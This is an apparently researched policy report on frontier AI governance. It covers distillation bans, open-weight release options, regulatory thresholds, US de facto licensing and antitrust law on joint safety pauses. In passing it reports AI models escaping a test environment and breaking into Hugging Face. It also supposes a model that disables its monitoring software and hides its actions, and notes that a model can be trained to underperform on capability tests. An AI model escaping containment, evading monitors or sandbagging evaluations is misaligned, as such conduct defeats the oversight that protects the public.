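Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's later sharp improvement at hacking to its own training exercises, and Moonshot said the same of K3.1 Pro. Both companies have a reason to play down copying. But if they and The Decoder are right, a ban on distillation would slow Chinese models' general progress more than their progress in hacking, and so would protect American labs' sales more than the public.

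The effect on smaller companies depends on the wording of the ban. A ban on fake accounts and on evading blocks would still let a start-up pay for a model openly and learn from its outputs, if its contract allowed this. A ban on training with any closed model's outputs would let the leading labs decide who could compete with them. It could also apply to academics who use such outputs in research.

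Congress has mainly targeted foreign companies. The House has passed a bill that would use export controls and sanctions to deter the theft of American models, according to Huxiu, but in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to enact it. A bipartisan bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on preventing distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Companies also want to warn each other about such attacks, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane 2026) supports a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate cooperation on security.

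Labs can also make distillation harder without a new law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation history in ways that exposed the model's reasoning. The restriction also applies to honest customers, but it does not require a court to decide who counts as a competitor.

### Between open and closed

A developer can also choose a course between publishing the weights at once and never publishing them.

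| Course | How it works | What it does for safety | What it does for competition and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer lets testers or paying customers use the model before it publishes the weights | Testers may find a serious danger while the developer can still stop | Everyone gets the weights, usually soon |
| Delayed release | The developer waits a fixed period, or until closed models have had the same ability for some time | Defenders have longer to repair software | Everyone gets the weights, but of an older model |
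| Hosted access | Customers use the model on the provider's computers | The provider can monitor, ban users and withdraw the model | Customers can use the model but depend on the provider |

Staged release is already common. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Z.ai planned about two weeks of tests with selected security partners before it released GLM-5.3's weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced immediate hosted access and promised the weights by 4 November, about 12 days later. Two weeks is long enough to test a model but not to fix much of the world's software. Testing protects people only if a bad result would stop the release, so developers should say in advance which results would stop it.

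A longer delay would protect people better but harm competitors more. Suppose developers could release a model's weights only after a closed model had offered the same overall ability for 180 days. A closed model reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026, so Moonshot would have had to wait until the end of February 2027. Businesses could have bought hosted access in the meantime, but a hospital that needed to run the model on its own servers would have had to use an older one. Such a rule in the United States or Europe would also bind Amazon more reliably than Moonshot.

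Hosted access could support more competition if the developer licensed several companies to run the model. They would compete on price, and each would have to monitor for misuse. But more companies would hold the weights, so thieves would have more targets.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for combining technical safeguards, new standards and societal preparation for misuse. AISI also expects combinations to work best, but warns that no current approach guarantees safety.

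A developer could also publish a general model without the most dangerous skills and keep a specialised hacking model behind identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their strongest cyber tools this way. But separating these abilities is hard. In Moonshot's experiment, K3.1 Pro still solved four out of five hacking tasks after the company had removed the security data.

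## Do safety rules shut out smaller companies?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, takes specialists and time. If a law requires such tests, or audits and licences, they add a fixed cost that burdens small companies most, as the GDPR's fixed costs do. Critics conclude that safety rules protect the leading companies, and that some of these companies ask for the rules for this reason. They call this regulatory capture, when an industry shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public.

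### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic is the main target of this accusation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for government power to block those that fail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks compared the proposal to the offices that license American drivers and warned that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

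Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, made the fixed-cost argument in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), writing that Anthropic can hire people to understand complex rules but "a ten-person start-up cannot". He concluded that rules written for a company of Anthropic's size are "not public protections: They are barriers to entry". Miller compared them to an approval process for generic drugs that the makers of the original drugs had designed to be unaffordable. He also quoted the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

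Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that companies act strategically when governments write rules and sometimes attempt regulatory capture, drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy law and cloud computing. But not all large companies want stricter rules. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a bill that would have applied mainly to companies of their size.

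### Which developers the rules cover

Amodei replied on X in August that Anthropic designs its proposals to hold back the leading developers, itself included, and to help the smaller companies competing with them. He cited California's SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. Anthropic had earlier said it proposed an early version of this exemption. Amodei overstated the exemption, because smaller developers of frontier models still have to file reports. But the more expensive duties apply only above that revenue threshold.

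Proposals in Congress also focus on large companies. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that used the same $500 million threshold. Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that developers above the threshold would have to hire a licensed verifier and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Obernolte's later bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides large developers into two tiers. Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal in June, alongside Amodei's essay.

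| Rule or proposal | Who has the main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million a year | None required |
| June House draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Licensed verifier, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Independent audit, every year |
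| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, but with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | The yearly audit, and a licensed assessor who reports at least every six months |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, with more than $500 million of AI revenue or more than $1 billion of AI research spending a year | Independent evaluator, regularly |

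Miller's ten-person start-up would not have to pay for an audit under any of these. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, is busy 35 per cent of the time and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 80 million chip-hours and cost about $160 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. A company that can afford this is large by ordinary standards, even if it is smaller than OpenAI or Google.

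The FRONTIER Act is harsher than SB 53 on developers just below its size thresholds. Every developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million faces no fine.

### What an exemption saves

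Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost every covered developer a fixed $5 million a year, and each would otherwise keep 10 per cent of its revenue as profit. The exemption in the last column covers companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of profit, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 100% | Nothing |
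| $500 million | 1% | 10% | Nothing |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company would lose its entire profit and the largest would barely be affected. This supports Sacks and Miller's argument about rules that apply to everyone. The exemption solves the problem for the two smaller companies but creates a new one for companies that grow past the line. A company whose revenue rises from $500 million to $501 million has to spend $5 million. A government could avoid this by paying part of the bill. For example, companies could pay 1 per cent of their revenue above $500 million, reaching the full $5 million at $1 billion.

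An exemption also cannot protect small companies from rules that affect their suppliers. Most of them build on other companies' models, and a supplier with $50 billion of sales has no reason to raise its prices over a $5 million cost. A rule that delays a model or forces its withdrawal hurts small companies much more. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 19 days in June, its customers lost access to the model, including any start-up whose product depended on it.

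### What an exemption costs in safety

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Suppose an exempt company with revenue of $50 million builds a model that could help someone cause $10 billion of damage, and that $5 million of testing a year would halve the risk. If the chance of the disaster without testing is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected damage is $1 million a year. Testing would prevent $500,000 of that, far less than it costs, so the exemption makes sense. If the chance is 1 in 100, testing would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, ten times its cost.

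The break-even chance is the cost of testing divided by the damage it would prevent in a disaster. Here that is $5 million divided by half of $10 billion, or 1 in 1,000. The company's revenue affects only whether it can pay for the tests and whether it could pay for the damage afterwards, not the break-even chance. A company with revenue of $50 million could not pay $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than it gives a rich company.

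A law can therefore require companies to test their models without making them pay for the tests. If ten exempt companies had models that needed full tests, the government could cover the tests for $50 million a year, half of what the June draft would have authorised annually for CAISI. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they examine. If companies contributed to the fund according to their revenue, it would solve the problem of fixed costs as well.

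Money would not immediately solve the shortage of evaluators because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a mature industry of independent evaluators does not exist yet. If there are only a few, the largest developers can outbid smaller ones and book them first, and the queues Sacks predicted could form. The FRONTIER Act accounts for this by giving developers a year after the government licenses the first assessor with room for clients. It also limits these assessments to very large developers.

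### Why a compute threshold can miss strong models

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because developers can count it before a model exists and because it used to track ability fairly well. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave reason to doubt that it still does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. SB 53 did not require a report on those models, although Anthropic publishes its own. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover any of them that used more than that.

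The same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some strong models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that, because regulation relied on this threshold, it did not cover a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

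Anthropic's disclosure covers most, but not all, of its models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that this is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold that covered only those models would still include the company's most capable ones, but it would miss a model that reached the same abilities a year later with less compute.

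Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that this happens because better software lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, the same drop would take about 15 months.

The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because it would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Raising it makes sense when chips become cheaper and ordinary companies start to cross it with harmless models. But better algorithms also give models below the threshold dangerous abilities, and the department could not lower the threshold to cover them without a new law.

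Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June. At the prices above, training such a model would cost about $16 million instead of $160 million, so a duty that costs $5 million to meet would add almost a third to the cost. A lower compute threshold therefore needs a test of company size as well. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. This is plausible but hard to check, since developers keep their figures secret for competitive reasons.

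### Revenue, compute or ability?

| Trigger | What it shows | Dangerous models it misses | How companies can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Whether the developer can pay | Those from well-funded companies with few sales | Stay below the line, or license the model to a separate company |
| Research spending | Whether the developer can build a strong model | Those from efficient developers | Move spending to partners |
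| Compute | Roughly how strong the model may be | Those with better algorithms | Build on outputs from someone else's model |
| Tested ability | What the model can do | Those whose abilities the tests fail to bring out | Train the model to do badly on the test |

Whether a rule requires both of its triggers or only one matters as much as the numbers. A start-up that raised $4 billion, spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would escape SB 53's main duties because it has no revenue. It would also escape the FRONTIER Act's main duties, because that bill requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover the start-up if its model passed 10^25 operations, because either revenue or spending is enough.

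Basing the testing requirement on a model's abilities comes closest to what legislators care about, but a regulator then has to test a model to find out whether the requirement applies. A cheap screening test can reduce the cost. If 200 developers each paid $50,000 for screening, and five models were flagged for full tests at $5 million each, the total would be $35 million. Full tests for all 200 would cost $1 billion. For open-weight models, the government can run the screening without asking the developer, as the UK's AISI did with GLM-5.2.

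Testers would have to work hard to bring out a model's abilities, since a developer would gain from a low score. They would also have to choose what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Any developer can calculate this single number, but Kaplan notes that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Moonshot found that some of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill came from exercises in its later training, so a trigger based on loss alone could have missed it.

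A test can also compare a model with the best ones available instead of with a fixed list of dangers. Amodei favours stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, because this helps companies that are catching up. But a weapon that a model could help build last year is just as dangerous after a better model appears. A relative test is fair to challengers only until their models can do serious harm, and then a fixed limit has to apply.

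### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States began to control the release of frontier models in 2026 without passing a law. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of hacking ability. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", regardless of revenue or compute. Developers may then let the government examine the model before release, for up to 30 days according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026).

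The order calls the arrangement voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, so the action also stopped domestic sales. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

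On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think the process "should become the long-term default". A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

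The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. The center's Adam Conner calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, since companies saw what happened to Anthropic. The conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June, and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

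The argument is persuasive about the strongest models, because a company that refused to give the government an early look would risk an export order. It is less persuasive about the whole market, because most developers have no model that would qualify. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The Next Web reported that it leaves out open-weight models, whereas Amodei wrote in August that the government reportedly planned to test those that came close to the frontier.

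### Whom the American system helps

A delay costs a leading company far more than an audit does. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, or $5.4 billion a month. If a new model would have raised monthly revenue by 5 per cent, a 30-day wait would cost about $270 million, more than 50 times the $5 million in the example above. Developers behind the frontier do not have to wait, so they get a month to catch up, which is the opposite of what Sacks and Miller predict.

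But a 30-day wait would hurt a small developer that does build a covered model more than it would hurt Anthropic, which can keep selling its older models. A start-up with one product has nothing else to sell, and salaries and rented chips over that time could use up a good part of its remaining money.

The order also affects customers. Before it, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who received their strongest models first, often large businesses. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. Whether the companies or the government choose, a large bank is more likely to be on the list than a small security company that competes to protect it. Chinese developers of open-weight models may also gain, since they can publish without asking Washington.

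Secret criteria help companies on good terms with the administration. Conner points out that a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor release its own, and no outsider could check why. He notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that a regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power". It preferred the existing arrangement, under which Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given CAISI early access since 2024.

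A published law could reduce this risk. Legislators could adopt protections from Anthropic's proposal, such as requiring the agency to go to court to block a model, act only on listed violations, and treat models with the same abilities alike. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would instead make early access compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days ahead. A small developer would then at least know how long to plan for.

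### Motive and effect

Anthropic's motives are hard to establish from its proposals. It has asked for fines that grow with revenue, a power that could be used to block its own models, and a compute threshold that it expects to affect it more than most. But it can easily bear these burdens, and it already does much of what it wants the law to require. It has also asked for channels to report distillation, which would help it stop rivals from copying its models.

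A safety law should be judged by whether it works, for example by preventing attacks with biological weapons, and not by whether Anthropic gains or loses from it. Amodei concedes that regulation "is often both ineffective and burdensome", which is a reason to assess each duty separately. Still, because a company may have a commercial motive for proposing a rule, legislators should check most carefully the definitions and thresholds that would cover its rivals but not the company itself.

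In his reply to Sacks, Jeremy Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although food safety rules are easier for chains to follow than for family businesses. The comparison shows that inspections and competition can coexist, but it shows little about approvals before release, because restaurants do not have to wait a month for permission to change their menus.

Leading companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign laws, finds that modest bills matching existing industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. These modest rules cost leading companies almost nothing, and the harm is to safety rather than competition.

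OpenAI's proposal for a federal law shows a similar pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal describes preemption, the power of federal law to displace state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would need to work. Preemption can help small companies, because following one law costs less than following several. But if the federal law is weak, preemption also frees the leading companies from stronger state rules. Anthropic wants Congress to displace state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict as those Anthropic has proposed.

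Capture is a greater danger if the companies write the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed with industry a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested something similar, and Amodei supports the idea. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency. But if members voted according to what they paid, the largest labs would decide which tests their smaller rivals had to pass. Some labs also want an antitrust exemption so they can work together on safety. Small developers would need board seats and a right to appeal to someone the large labs do not pay.

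## May competing companies agree to slow down for safety?

A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore argued that the leading labs should slow down together, and AI companies have asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that they can. Regulators have reason to be suspicious, because rivals in a cartel also agree to hold back their products.

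### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

If all the oil producers in a region agree to pump less, scarcity will raise prices even if the producers never discuss them. American courts therefore treat an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, much like price-fixing. Such an agreement is normally per se illegal under section 1 of the Sherman Act, whatever the companies' reasons.

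Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause could fall under this rule, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even if prices didn't change during a pause, customers would be paying for a model that would otherwise have improved. The US Justice Department has challenged an agreement to hold back technology before. In 1969 it sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduced exhaust pollution, and the companies settled without admitting that they had conspired.

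A court might still apply the rule of reason, which would let the labs argue that the pause did more good than harm. The Supreme Court did this in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, because sports teams have to agree on some rules to offer a product at all. Judges also hesitate to condemn a type of agreement automatically when they have little experience of it, and no court has ruled on an AI safety pause.

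Under the rule of reason, courts judge whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but the labs would be arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected an argument like this in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, saying that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and unsafe work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. In 1986 it rejected a similar argument from Indiana dentists, who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers because, they said, the insurers might approve inadequate treatment.

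Labs could try to argue that their case differs from the engineers'. The society's ban covered every project, however simple, whereas a pause could be limited to models that had failed a particular test. Felstead also suggests that a court might be more lenient because catastrophic risks from AI fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a badly built bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, which weakens this distinction.

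A lab's lawyers have to consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as the chance of losing it. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of a joint pause. Felstead argues that the threat of these lawsuits deters labs from cooperating even where a court would eventually side with them.

### Three ways to pause, and one way to be told to

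The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, published in 2023. Their scheme starts with tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

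Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the labs promise | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with one another to have their models tested, report failures and pause | High, because a court may treat it as a per se illegal output restriction |
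| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but one lab's failure would still hold back another's products |
| Legal requirement | Nothing. A law orders them to pause | None |

The mutual auditor may not get labs around the law, because American courts can find an agreement among rivals that have signed nothing with one another. In a case decided by a federal appeals court in 2000, the retailer Toys "R" Us had made separate deals with toy manufacturers, each of which agreed to limit its sales to discount clubs as long as the others did too. The court upheld a finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another. Labs that accepted an auditor's terms because their rivals had accepted them would be in a similar position.

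The auditor does improve the labs' chances in another way. If an independent body runs objective tests and has no discretion over the result, a rival cannot trigger a pause to suit its own sales. Felstead thinks this could support an argument for the rule of reason, though he does not predict that the argument would succeed.

A company may lawfully pause in response to what its rivals do, as long as it decides for itself. Voluntary pausing has not worked so far. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

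### Why a reliable pause is easier to prosecute

Labs may ignore appeals to slow down even if all of them would prefer to. Suppose two labs can each release a model now or wait three months. If both release, each loses $30 million, because rushing makes an accident more likely and an accident would hurt the whole industry. The table shows what one lab gains or loses, compared with both waiting.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
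|---|---|---|
| **Lab waits** | Nothing | Loses $60 million |
| **Lab releases** | Gains $40 million | Loses $30 million |

Whatever the rival does, the lab does better by releasing. The rival has the same choice, so both release and each loses $30 million.

A penalty of more than $40 million for breaking a promise to wait would remove the gain from releasing early. But the two labs would also need a way to detect breaches. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million.

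Each of these would give a plaintiff evidence. The promise is the agreement itself, the inspector's reports show that each lab knew the other was complying, and the penalty shows that both meant to be bound. Price-fixing cartels need the same tools to stop members from cheating. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire". Anthropic's research institute, in a June 2026 essay that he discusses, said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, each of which would add a term to the contract.

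Labs might rely on their reputations, or on the threat that rivals will stop waiting too, instead of a written penalty. This leaves less evidence but makes the pause easier to break, particularly for a lab that expects one early release to put it permanently ahead.

### From guidelines to a lawsuit

In 2000, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines for companies working with competitors, including "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, dissented, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

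Early in 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs. The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines by early December.

In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an antitrust exemption. A summary from Schiff's office lists Google among the bill's supporters and presents it mainly as a defence against distillation by Chinese companies. But the bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the development of AI. Its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress does not seem to have enacted the exemption by early December.

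In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July could take over much of the internet. He argued that labs could keep training models but should take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had.

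Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he suggested a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

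OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

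On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

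### How strong is *Buist v. Anthropic*?

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies made their agreement in the open, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

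The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they do not need to. Good motives would be no defence if a court applied the per se rule, and *Professional Engineers* would make safety a difficult defence under the rule of reason too.

The plaintiffs' weakest point is the alleged agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since companies may lawfully act alike without one. Altman's promise to let in evaluators would not limit OpenAI's output, and a public statement in favour of slowing down is not a commitment to any particular delay. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it shows that the labs were in contact, but they could have been discussing tests or security.

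The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing stronger models through the autumn, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that those models would have been better, or would have arrived sooner, without the agreement.

A public offer to coordinate can break the law even if no competitor accepts it. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its management used a conference call with investors to signal how it and its rival could stop undercutting each other. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. Amodei's position is better, since he named no price or date and said that some coordination would need the government's support. But other executives may decide it is safer to say less in public, and outsiders would then know less about the labs' plans.

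The court does not seem to have ruled on any of these questions by early December.

### Washington's response

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

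Such an agreement does not protect the companies from antitrust law, even with the president's signature. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it.

The FTC's chair and the administration were both sceptical of an exemption. The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the requested exemption as "broad", whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver.

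In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and govern the overall pace of development.

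On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a plan that depends more on the labs themselves. According to The Next Web, they suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits as developers show that their safeguards are adequate. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses both companies' plans as pacing, but they carry different legal risks. A common ceiling on ability is closer to an output restriction than anything Altman had endorsed in September. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan criticised the measure OpenAI had suggested for the limits, but offered to work with OpenAI on it. The *Buist* plaintiffs could present this exchange as another offer and reply.

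### A 90-day pause under the Schiff-Banks bill

The bill would make some pauses lawful. For example, suppose that three American labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell most of the leading models. Alder's tests show that its newest model can switch off the software that monitors it and hide what it has done. Birch and Cedar are training similar models. The three labs agree that for 90 days none of them will release or further train any model that scores above a set level on a common test. They hire an outside evaluator to check that they comply.

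The bill covers only listed dangers, including help with developing biological, chemical or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, theft by certain foreign countries, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or control it. Alder's model fits the last of these. The labs could not use the exemption to delay a model over concerns that it might put people out of work or spread false news.

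Alder may tell Birch and Cedar what it found without notifying the government, if it acts in good faith and solely to deal with the danger. Birch and Cedar must have internal controls that limit other uses of the information. If Birch's sales team used it to win over Alder's customers, Birch would lose its protection.

Before the pause begins, the labs must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for approval, so they could start an hour later, which makes the exemption useful in an emergency. But if they stopped work on Monday and sent the notice on Thursday, the exemption would not cover the first three days. They would probably need to send a new notice to extend the pause to 180 days, since the original would not describe the longer restriction.

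The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to decide whether to go to court, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why the three labs had stopped releasing models. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause and does not require the labs to report when it ends.

**Exclusive purpose.** No more than an "insubstantial part" of the labs' action may serve any other purpose. Suppose that Birch's new model was running late anyway, and one of its directors wrote to a colleague that the pause had saved the company from a bad year. A court would have to decide whether Birch joined the pause for that benefit or merely received it. If the labs also agreed not to cut the price of their existing models, they would clearly fail the test.

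The bill also lists conduct that remains illegal, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but this list limits only the clause on sharing information. Price-fixing would fail the purpose test in any case, but a boycott might not. If a fourth lab refused to pause and the other three cut off its access to their tools, they could argue they did so purely for safety.

**Burden of proof.** The exemption is a defence, so the labs would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. Suppose they have 20 million American subscribers between them, and a jury finds that the pause made each subscription worth $2 less per month. Over three months the loss would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. Under American antitrust law, the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the conspirators.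 It is unclear whether Alder, which had only wanted to contain its model, would lose its protection because of the Birch director's message.

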